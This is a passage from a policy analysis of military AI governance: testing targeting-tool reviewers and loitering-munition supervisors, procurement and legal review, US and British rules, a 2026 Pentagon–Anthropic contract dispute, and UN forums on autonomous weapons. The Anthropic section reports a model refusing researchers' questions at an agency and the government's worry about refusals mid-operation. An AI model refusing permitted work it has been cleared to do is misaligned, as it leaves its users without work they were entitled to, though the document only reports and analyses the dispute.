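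The duty to test can still be the same for everyone, because the reason for it applies to both jobs. People tire, trust what has worked before and lose track of what a machine is doing. The shootdowns show that the duty should not depend on whether a system uses AI. A common clause could require the state to test the people who will use a system under realistic conditions, count mistakes in both directions, and test again after any change that could affect the result. An annex for each kind of system could specify the measures.

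Moving a system to a new region may count as such a change. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that a model validated only in temperate Europe may perform worse in the tropics, and that users may not notice. Reviewers who learned when to distrust the software in one theatre could then trust it at the wrong moments in another. The researchers also criticise existing frameworks for military AI for setting out principles such as human oversight without concrete metrics. They propose separate regulation for AI-based systems, which makes sense for testing the model but not for testing the crew.

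A poor test result may not be the operator's fault, so the state should examine the equipment, orders and staffing before it blames the operator. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper, treats brittleness and opacity as design problems and holds that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once an army fields a system. The timing example supports this view, since training could not recover the missing 2 seconds if the times are already the shortest possible. But the Patriot and Aegis had similar functions, yet the two services gave their crews very different habits. Commanders also created the danger to the F-18 with a new procedure that no designer had planned.

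Pass marks should differ even more than measures. A team reviewing strikes on houses can usually wait, so a rule can require a high catch rate and let the team work slowly. On a ship under missile attack, a wrong abort may kill the crew, and supervisors may be unable to meet a requirement to stop 95 per cent of mistaken launches. If so, the commander could restrict automatic fire to times and sectors in which civilian aircraft are unlikely to appear. Lowering the mark until supervisors pass would be wrong, because it would certify a safeguard that does not work.

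No treaty should set numerical pass marks yet. The West Point experiment tested people on a simple visual task, and the air-defence cases show how people failed but not how often. Armed forces would first have to run trials like these with serving reviewers and supervisors, and share enough of the results for others to judge what counts as good performance. They may resist, because a published catch rate of, say, 60 per cent would be hard to explain after a wrongful strike.

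The timing test needs less preparation because its lowest acceptable result can be calculated. If supervisors cannot stop a weapon before it strikes, the state cannot count the abort button as a precaution, though it may still be able to use the weapon lawfully within tight limits set before launch.

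## Building the human role into legal review, purchasing and supplier terms

A ministry can run realistic trials only if its contract gives testers access to the software. It also needs a budget for enough reviewers to spend 15 minutes on each target nomination. People with no role in approving attacks make most of these contract and budget decisions, often years before an operation. Suppose one ministry buys a tool that ranks people and buildings as possible targets, and a loitering munition that finds its own targets.

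### From requirement to contract

Staff officers begin by writing down what the ministry needs. These requirements can affect human control even when they don't mention it. If they ask for a munition that can search for two hours, the officer who launches it will have to make a judgement that holds for two hours. If they ask for a tool that produces 1,200 nominations a shift and say nothing about reviewers, they have in effect chosen hasty reviews.

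Purchasing officers and the supplier then agree on what the ministry will receive. For both products, the contract should entitle the ministry to test results, logs and advance notice of updates. The munition also needs limits on area and duration that it cannot change, and the tool needs a screen that shows the evidence behind each nomination. If the contract leaves these out, the ministry may have to pay for them later or go without.

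*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), examines how states are changing their purchasing procedures to adopt military AI faster. Procurement mainly turns strategic needs into equipment, but states also use it to carry out legal obligations and political commitments. SIPRI writes that it can do this for responsible military AI "only if deliberately structured to do so". SIPRI's notice of an event for the expert group (2026) described procurement as the phase in which states specify how people and machines will interact. According to a SIPRI essay, this is hard because armed forces have too few people who understand AI and because their suppliers now include start-ups from outside the traditional defence industry. A ministry that buys faster without hiring people who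 understand AI will probably let the supplier decide more of the human role.

States that import military AI also risk becoming dependent on its supplier. In *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, Arguello gives them five questions to ask before signing a contract and stresses auditability and secure decommissioning.

The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) is a toolkit covering nine stages of a system's life, from before development to review, reuse or retirement. The project's researchers wrote it with 49 people working in technical, military, legal and political fields. It defines human agency as the capacity to understand and foresee what a system will do, to decide in time, and to act in a way that affects the system's use. It mainly recommends setting boundaries early, keeping developers and users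 in contact, and training people at every stage. For example, reviewers who find that the ranking tool keeps nominating ambulance drivers need to tell its engineers.

The toolkit's definition of agency allows it to cover both weapons and decision support. But its last recommendation is that policymakers develop their own ways of applying the practices to specific types of system and context. The toolkit also records what experienced people recommend but does not measure whether the practices work.

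The table shows who decides the human role at each stage. Its examples of national policy are US Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, and Britain's JSP 936, on AI in defence.

| Stage | Who decides about the human role | Main rule for the munition | Main rule for the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Staff officers | Weapons policy, such as Directive 3000.09 | AI policy, such as JSP 936 |
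| Contract | Purchasing officers and the supplier | Contract terms | Contract terms and the supplier's usage policy |
| Legal review | Government lawyers | Article 36, or a national equivalent | Disputed |
| Trial | Test engineers | Weapons-testing rules | AI policy |
| Training | Service schools and commanders | Weapons policy | AI policy |
| Fielding | Senior officials, then commanders | Senior approval, with exemptions | Varies by country |
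| Update | The supplier and the programme office | Retesting after some changes | Software rules |
| Retirement | The programme office | Disposal rules | Contract terms on data and models |

### Whether legal review reaches the tool

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

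Lawyers who review the munition ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether people can direct it at a specific military objective. They can also approve it with conditions, for example that it be used only against active radars, for missions of up to 30 minutes, and outside towns. These conditions determine much of the human role because they set out which judgements the officer must make before launch.

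Nobody disputes that the munition needs a review, but whether the tool needs one depends on the words "means or method" in Article 36. The ICRC argues that software integrated into a weapon is part of a means of warfare, so a tool that sends coordinates straight to a launcher would need a review. It also argues that separate software can count as a method if it shapes how people use weapons, because a method is a way of conducting hostilities. An army that approves attacks from a machine-ranked list fights differently from one whose analysts build each file by hand, even if both drop the same bombs. The purpose of Article 36 also supports this reading, because states review weapons to find legal problems before anyone is hurt, and a flaw in the tool could affect hundreds of attacks.

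The case against legal review of these tools starts from the ordinary meaning of "means" and "method" of warfare. A means is something people use to inflict harm, and armies have long bought maps, cameras and radios without treating them as weapons. Lawyers usually understand a method as a tactic, such as starving civilians or pretending to surrender. If a method included everything that influences an attack, weather forecasts would need legal review. The standard review question also suits software badly, because a careful person can use almost any ranking tool lawfully. The lawyers might conclude only that the tool is lawful if officers check its output, which officers already had to do.

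A state can give reviews the same scope as the duty of judgement, which leaves out weather forecasts, so the forecast objection is weaker than it looks. The point about the standard question also applies to the munition. Many weapons are lawful only in some uses, so the useful part of a review is often the conditions it sets on use. For the tool, lawyers could require a minimum time for each check, or forbid its use in a region where nobody has measured its errors.

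The ICRC's argument about integrated software seems sound. Its argument about methods is less certain if it means that the program itself is a method, and more convincing if the method is the whole procedure: the tool, the number of reviewers, the time they get and the rule for approving an attack. On that reading, lawyers should review the procedure when the army adopts it, and again if commanders cut the number of reviewers, even if the software has not changed. A ministry that rejects the ICRC's reading can still order the same review as national policy, since Article 36 does not stop it from reviewing more than the treaty requires.

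### Senior approval for weapons and general rules for AI

The United States attaches its most specific duties to weapons, and one document, Directive 3000.09, governs much of the process from requirement to fielding. Deputy Defense Secretary Ash Carter issued it in 2012, and the department last revised it in 2023. Besides its clause on appropriate levels of human judgement, the directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that operators must have training and doctrine that explain the system's limits in realistic conditions, and an interface that is "readily understandable to trained operators".

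The directive has large exceptions. The weapons that do not need the senior review, listed in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), include supervised systems that strike materiel to protect bases from sudden or saturation attacks. A Patriot battery that fires automatically at missiles is therefore probably exempt. Breaking Defense reports that the deputy secretary can also waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". Congress now requires the department to report each waiver within 30 days and give its reason and expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. But DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department says little about how it applies the directive. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether senior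 approval has ever changed a weapon's design.

Directive 3000.09 covers the ranking tool only if it forms part of a weapon system. Otherwise the department relies on broader guidance, including a 2021 memo with six tenets of responsible AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects and published the results in October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Four of the 10 officials said that their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. In February, the office that helps teach the tenets had filled only three of its 10 posts.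 Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. Ten projects are too few to estimate how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage, but the survey suggests that general guidance does little when it is not binding and lacks staff to support it.

Britain's general rules are in a directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers AI throughout defence, including in weapons, headquarters and pay offices. Each defence organisation must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks across a system's life. Riskier projects need more senior approval. The ranking tool therefore goes to a named official without anyone having to show that it is a weapon. British weapons also need legal review, because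 the United Kingdom is a party to the protocol. The disadvantage is that, because the directive covers both target lists and payrolls, a team must recognise how much more dangerous a target list is.

| System | Directive 3000.09 | 2021 US memo | JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munition that matches radar signals to a stored library | Yes | Only if it counts as AI | Only if it counts as AI |
| Munition that recognises targets by machine learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
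| Separate ranking tool that uses machine learning | No | Yes | Yes |
| Target database that staff update by hand | No | No | No |

The last row matters because the school in Minab stood in such a database as a military building.

The American rules may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" (quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego). In his letter a week later, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or curtailed human judgement. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version had appeared by the end of that month, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language summary of a *Washington Post* report. The 2023 text is therefore the last one known to be in force. A drafter using JSP 936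 should check whether the ministry has amended the 2024 edition.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for an update to the directive's definitions rather than a complete rewrite. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a Senate bill (Coons and Reed, 2026), would put review and verification into statute for both autonomous weapons and AI capabilities. That would reduce the difference in legal force between the two American sets of rules and prevent a later defence secretary from removing the requirements by memo. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel has approved rules on both subjects, but that approval does not make them law.

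### Reuse, updates and retirement

A targeting tool can enter service without passing through most of these stages. Suppose a ministry buys a document-search assistant on an ordinary office licence. An intelligence unit then connects it to phone records and asks it to list the men in a district who behave like known fighters. The purchase requirement did not cover targeting, so no lawyer has reviewed this use, no engineer has measured the assistant's errors in that district, and nobody has trained the officers who will read the list.

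American policy makes this route more likely. Trump's June memorandum also directed the Pentagon to adapt commercial and open-source AI for military use. A software instruction in effect since 8 September directs the department to consider existing and commercial products before it develops new ones, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Reuse saves money, and widely used software may have fewer faults, so a ban would be a poor answer. The ministry can review each use instead of the purchase. The licence would state the approved uses, and staff could not put the assistant's output on a target list until lawyers and testers had examined that use.

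Updates cause a similar problem for products that have passed every review. The September instruction requires people to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and teams must record which models and versions they used. These checks on code are sensible, but an update can pass them all and still change what people have to do.

In the invented district described earlier, which has 10,000 men, 100 of them fighters, the tool marked 90 fighters and 495 other men. Suppose an update raises the number of fighters it marks to 95, so the supplier's release notes could truthfully advertise better detection. The update also raises the share of other men wrongly marked from 5 to 8 per cent, or 792 men. The list grows from 585 names to 887, and the proportion of fighters on it falls from about 15 to 11 per cent. If the same officers review the list in the same time, they have a third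 less time for each name.

An update to the munition can make the abort button much less effective. In the earlier timing example, a weapon diving from 950 metres at 50 metres per second gave supervisors enough warning to stop about 95 per cent of wrongful attacks. Suppose new software raises the diving speed to 80 metres per second so that air defences have less time to react. The warning shrinks to about 12 seconds, and supervisors stop only about a quarter of wrongful attacks, even though their screens and instructions have not changed.

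Directive 3000.09 calls for new testing if a system's operating state changes, such as through machine learning. The ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews recommends another review when a modification alters a weapon's function. An engineer could reasonably say that an update that makes a weapon dive faster does neither. A better trigger for retesting and review would be any change in the number of nominations per reviewer, the proportion that are wrong, the warning time, the types of target, the area or duration of search, or what the user sees. The supplier would have to declare such changes with each update, and the ministry would repeat only the tests and legal work that those changes affect.

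Armed forces have good reason to resist slower reviews. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) discusses how to improve weapons reviews when battlefield technology changes faster than militaries do. In September the Pentagon told its office for unmanned systems to prototype a purchasing process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026).

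The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reports that, under the Pentagon's recent memo on counter-drone weapons, lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. The services will not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. An official who refuses a request to use such a weapon must document the reason, but the published summary mentions no such duty for approvals. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since reissued the memo, so these details need checking against the corrected version.

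Fast approval is easier to justify for defending a base against drones than for a system that lists people to attack. Drones may strike the base while officials wait for a signature, and repeating the safety review of an unchanged weapon protects nobody. But the exception for new risks helps only if officials count a shorter warning time as a new risk.

A ministry also needs a rule for retiring systems, at least for the tool that nominates targets. It can destroy old munitions, but the names a withdrawn tool nominated may stay in a target database for years. If the ministry withdrew the tool for being unreliable, staff should recheck every entry that depended on it.

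### Supplier terms as private rules

A supplier can limit how its product is used through the contract or by training a model to refuse certain requests. With a contractual limit, the user can still go ahead and argue about it later, but a refusal stops the work at once. Either can affect the human role, as a 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, showed.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post based on the court's opinion, describes the contract terms each side wanted. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but kept bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it, and the company refused. On 3 March he formally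 determined that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that Anthropic argued current models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions on their own. Anthropic also said that some AI surveillance is lawful only because the law has not caught up. Her Campus' *Automized Killings* reports that Hegseth accused the company of seeking a veto over military operations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that operational decisions belong to the military and that his company's exceptions concerned only broad areas of use.

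The designation rested on two laws, and the courts have ruled differently on each. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down the part based on a law about the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the part based on the other law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers manipulation by "any person". The majority held that it does not require hostile intent, but the dissenting judge thought that it did.

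The appeals court accepted the department's concern that lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also said that a potential military operation would violate its terms. However, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after deployment.

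On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, based on three earlier cases. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its contracts under the law that the appeals court considered, while Lin's injunction blocks the other designation.

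The strongest objection to such terms is that voters can remove a government but not a supplier. A headquarters that uses several companies' models could also face several sets of limits, and a commander can't plan around a model that might refuse halfway through an operation. These are good arguments against letting a supplier rule on individual attacks, but weaker ones against a company declining to sell its product for a stated use, because the ministry can buy from someone else. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that Lin made this point in March, when she temporarily blocked the designation and wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude". But the two cases can overlap, because a supplier may have to interpret a general limit in a particular case, as Anthropic's objection to a potential operation shows.

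The two bans also differ. The claim that a model is too unreliable to select targets alone is a technical one that the ministry can test and its lawyers need to know about. A ban on surveillance that the law allows is a policy choice, which a legislature has a better claim to make. The CCIA, a technology industry association, criticises the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for increasing uncertainty among contractors. If suppliers fear exclusion for insisting on limits, some may also become less open about what their products do badly. Ministries should therefore require suppliers to disclose known weaknesses and trained refusals before purchase, and test for both in trials.

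A contract term that allows "any lawful use" leaves the law and the ministry's own policy as the only limits. Since states disagree about how much human control the law requires, the term adds no protection for human control. Suppliers' own usage terms are not a reliable substitute, because they bind only one company's customers, the company can change them for commercial reasons, and it may be unable to see how a classified unit uses its product.

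Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare also seems to leave out software that nominates targets for an officer to approve, so its models could suggest targets in Iran without necessarily breaching it. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC that the company's terms also rule out battlefield management and weapons development, in an interview reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). If he is right, the terms might cover such software. A ministry should not have to interpret a supplier's terms to know whether an officer must check the suggested targets, so its own policy has to require the check whichever company supplies the model.

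## Choosing the forum and the legal form

A defence ministry can require its officers to check every target that software suggests, but that rule binds only its own forces. To influence other states, a drafter needs a forum where governments will discuss such a rule and a legal form they will accept. The two choices affect each other because each forum has its own members and way of deciding. States have discussed autonomous weapons mainly in one forum for a decade, but they have never chosen a forum for software that recommends targets.

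### Three places for decision support

Blanchard and Bruun describe three options. States could bring decision support into the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start a process for it alone, or leave it to general work on military AI without singling it out.

Joining the weapons talks would save time at the start. Delegates there already know the arguments about how people supervise complex machines and who answers for mistakes. Some measures they have discussed, such as audit trails and ways of investigating harmful incidents, would suit a target-ranking tool as well as a loitering munition.

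Adding decision-support software to the talks on autonomous weapons would make them less focused. Armed forces use this software for many more tasks than they use autonomous weapons for, so the talks could either cover only the software that most resembles a weapon or try to cover all of it. Blanchard and Bruun expect the wider discussion to become superficial, or to use up the time that combining the talks was meant to save. The expert group had ten days of formal meetings a year from 2024 to 2026, and needed the last night to finish a text on weapons alone. If it kept that schedule in 2027 and 2028 and gave half its time to software, it would have ten days for weapons over the two years.

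A separate process would let delegates start from what the software does. They could examine the surveillance data that feeds it and the human rights of the people in that data, which the weapons talks have largely ignored. Blanchard and Bruun suggest placing the process in a body that already discusses military AI, or setting up a working group under the expert group. Either way, delegates would first have to agree which software to cover. They would also need new research, for example on how far a commander may rely on a probability when the law requires a judgement about particular facts.

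Separate processes can also produce contradictory rules. Suppose a protocol on autonomous weapons counts an approval as human intervention only if the officer had time to refuse, while a code on decision support accepts any approval by a named officer. If an army's ranking tool sends approved targets straight to a launcher and the approving officer has no time to refuse, the system would be an autonomous weapon under the protocol but ordinary software under the code, and the army's lawyers would cite the code. As a remedy, Blanchard and Bruun propose that participants in the two processes exchange expertise and align the texts as they draft them.

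Discussing military AI as a whole avoids the problem of defining each type of system. Officials can consider logistics, intelligence and targeting together, and the resulting principles may cover uses that nobody has invented yet. But principles that never mention decision support are unlikely to contain detailed measures for it. A government could endorse human responsibility for military AI and still give reviewers twenty seconds to check each person proposed as a target.

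Blanchard and Bruun think the similarities and differences between the systems could justify any of these options, and that the choice depends on political and institutional willingness. Since they wrote in June 2025, governments have shown more of what they will accept.

### The existing forums

| Forum | What it covers | Who takes part | How it decides | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Conventional weapons, including autonomous ones | 128 parties | Consensus | Can produce binding protocols |
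| General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons | Autonomous weapons | 193 UN members | Vote | None, but they can launch negotiations |
| General Assembly resolutions on military AI | AI capabilities and the systems they enable | 193 UN members | Vote | None |
| REAIM summits | Military AI in general | 85 countries in February 2026 | Each government chooses whether to sign | Political commitment |
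| Political Declaration, led by the United States | Military AI in general | States that endorse it | Each government chooses whether to endorse | Political commitment |

None of these forums is now working on a binding rule for software that only recommends targets.

The convention works by consensus, so one determined government can stop a proposal that most parties support. By September 2026, 70 of the 128 parties wanted to negotiate a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch. But the convention includes the states that make and use the weapons. India, South Korea and Singapore gave versions of this reason for staying with it, according to the United Nations transcript of the September preparatory meeting.

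In the General Assembly, a minority cannot block a text. Its disarmament committee, the First Committee, adopted 63 drafts in 2025 and took recorded votes on 49 of them, according to the United Nations account of the session. The Assembly also includes at least 65 states that are not parties to the convention. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, describes how discussions on autonomous weapons expanded from Geneva to New York in 2025.

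The UN General Assembly treats military AI as a separate subject. Its first resolution on the subject, *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024), affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of AI capabilities and the systems they enable. That wording is broad enough to cover a ranking tool. The United Nations reported that 165 states voted for the draft in the First Committee, six abstained, and only North Korea and Russia voted against it.

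The United States supported the 2024 resolution but voted against its 2025 successor, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the American delegation saw the new text as a first step towards global governance of military AI.

The 2025 resolution was a small step. According to UNODA, it provided for three days of informal exchanges, where states could discuss existing and emerging proposals for norms. It also provided for a factual summary to the First Committee in 2026. The exchanges took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls them the first such gathering under UN auspices.

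The third REAIM summit met in La Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Of the 85 countries present, 35 signed a list of 20 principles, according to UNN's *US and China refuse joint declaration on military AI use*, which relays a Reuters report. The principles affirm human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and encourage clear chains of command, risk assessment, robust testing and, where national security allows, sharing information about national oversight. Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not. About 60 countries, including the United States, had earlier endorsed a more modest plan.

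The United States launched the Political Declaration in November 2023 but has since turned against broader UN work on the same subject. It is therefore unclear how much weight Washington still gives the declaration, although other states that endorsed it can keep applying it.

In October 2026 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) announced a forum on military AI for governments, companies and academics, together with voluntary guidelines for industry. ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026) reports that UNIDIR's new centre on AI has money from all five major nuclear powers, including the United States, Russia and China. The institute's head, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do, but it could commission the studies of decision support that Blanchard and Bruun say are missing.

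### The votes and the mandate of autumn 2026

When the expert group finished its text in September, it recommended that the convention's parties endorse the elements and decide by consensus how to continue. The parties were to decide at the Review Conference, which they hold every five years.

In early October the United States proposed a five-year process to develop a non-binding instrument. On 22 October, 50 countries, including France, said that human control over the use of force was urgent. *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, an AFP report in Excélsior, covers both events.

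On 29 October the First Committee approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons, by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained, according to The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for 'killer robots'*. This was the committee's vote, according to Anews, although AFP's reports attribute it to the General Assembly. The full Assembly votes separately, and in 2025 it did so on 1 December.

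The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) received 164 votes in favour and 6 against, with 7 abstentions. It asked the convention's parties to complete the set of elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to the draft quoted by Stop Killer Robots. The 2026 text called for the negotiation itself and had nearly the same support, although one vote was in committee and the other in the full Assembly.

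A state could cast one of the 163 votes without wanting a treaty, because an instrument need not be binding. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that spoke in favor of a treaty at the November conference.

It is less clear what the same Assembly session decided about military AI in general, because press accounts of the October vote cover only autonomous weapons. The December 2025 resolution is the latest with a well-documented result, and a drafter should check the session's records before treating it as current.

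The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Excélsior reported that Russia had already begun a procedural fight to keep the European Union from using the conference to denounce the war in Ukraine. Procedural disputes then prevented the parties from reviewing how states apply the convention and its existing protocols. Stop Killer Robots complained that the parties had shut campaigners and observers out of many discussions.

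The parties gave the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to continue developing an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether to make it a binding protocol. According to the conference president, Julien Thöni, some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop" (RTS, cited in Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

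Delegates can draft the same paragraphs whether the mandate says "negotiate" or "develop", but the verb changes what a government has promised. A state that agrees to negotiate accepts that the aim is an agreement, while a state that agrees to develop a text can work on it for two years and then decline to give it any force. Still, this mandate goes further than the earlier one, which called only for elements of an instrument rather than the instrument itself.

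Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument remained possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International saw it as two more years of postponement, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

### What governments and campaigners want

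The United States wants more expert work and no new binding rules. At the September meeting, its delegation asked for a mandate of several years, more sessions each year and subgroups on particular legal or technical questions. It argued that the group had run out of time to discuss how existing law applies and when states should review a modified weapon. It also wanted states to exchange information voluntarily about how they meet their obligations, so that the group could keep up with technology and practice. These arguments mainly explain why the United States wants a long process. It opposes binding rules because it objects to fixed standards.

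Russia considers existing law sufficient, but it calls the convention the best possible forum and says that discussion elsewhere would be counterproductive. It can block any proposal in the convention but not in the Assembly.

South Africa also warned against moving the talks elsewhere, fearing that several forums would deepen divisions among states, but it wants a negotiating mandate. A government's support for the convention therefore shows little about whether it wants a treaty.

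China's position is unclear. It told the September meeting that it supports the continuous development of rules within the convention and, according to AFP, says it favours a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe". It then abstained in October. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls this a carefully cultivated ambiguity. Because China has not specified the conditions, it can keep supporting a treaty in principle without ever accepting a draft.

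The treaty's supporters include Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Norway. Austria argued that without common rules each state would interpret the law for itself, and that more discussion would not settle what the group had failed to settle in its last week. New Zealand wanted common obligations that would last. Several of these governments disliked the cuts that other states had forced on the September text but thought enough remained to begin. Norway pointed to the convention's negotiations on explosive remnants of war in the early 2000s, which experts supported with separate meetings on particular subjects.

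Singapore gave the most careful argument for waiting. It shares the hope for binding rules but thinks a premature treaty would achieve little if the states with the most advanced weapons stayed out. Supporters of a treaty can point to the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which changed what many armies do even though the United States, Russia and China never joined it. Singapore's objection is therefore strong against a treaty meant to restrain the leading producers soon, but weaker against one meant to set a standard for other states and put pressure on the producers later.

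India asked states not to stigmatise new technology or impede legitimate research, and it warned against parallel mandates and rules. The United Kingdom wanted a mandate that had broad support and preserved September's consensus, but it did not ask for a treaty.

The ICRC told the meeting that the group had completed its task, so the only sensible next step was to create the instrument. It acknowledged that states still disagreed about banning unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people, but wanted them to settle this in the negotiations. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (Human Rights Watch, 2026), Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year negotiation because they feared that armies would build their practices around autonomous weapons before any rules existed. They blamed the lack of progress largely on states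 that had used the consensus rule to obstruct it.

A one-year deadline would have put pressure on undecided governments. It would probably not have moved the United States or Russia, which object to the direction of the talks as well as their speed. The American proposal of five years, starting in 2027, would run to about the end of 2031, and by then armies may have settled the matter in practice.

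### Coverage, precision and binding force

Most of these governments were arguing about whether rules on weapons should bind them, and few addressed whether the rules should also cover software that recommends targets. In September, Maat for Peace, an Egyptian organisation, did ask states to regulate other military uses of AI alongside bans on some weapons. The joint appeal by Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots covered only systems that select and engage targets.

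The question of how many systems a rule should cover is easily confused with the question of whether it should be binding, because the existing texts cover many systems but have little legal force. A government may praise general principles for military AI because it believes the same duty should apply to the officer at the screen and the officer at the launcher, or because nobody can enforce them.

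The principles from the 2026 REAIM summit had no more legal force than the texts from earlier summits and still covered military AI in general, but they were more specific, and far fewer governments signed them. Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR, who advised the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more specific policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrain themselves while rivals go ahead. If both are right, some of the earlier support depended on the texts being vague. But delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had also made governments reluctant to sign joint documents, so the fall in signatures has more than one cause.

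A drafter can't assume that the United States will accept a text merely because it is not binding. The United States led a general, non-binding declaration in 2023 and voted for a general, non-binding resolution in 2024. But it rejected the 2025 resolution because of what it might lead to, and declined to sign the 2026 principles.

Narrow coverage can be just as convenient. A government that uses target-ranking software but has few autonomous weapons could back a strict treaty on those weapons, give up little, and keep using the software as before.

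A drafter can find out what a government objects to by changing one feature of a proposal at a time. If the government would accept a cap on approvals per reviewer as voluntary guidance, it objects to binding force. If it would accept a binding duty of judgement without numbers, it objects to precision. If it would accept both for weapons but neither for software, it objects to the proposal's coverage.

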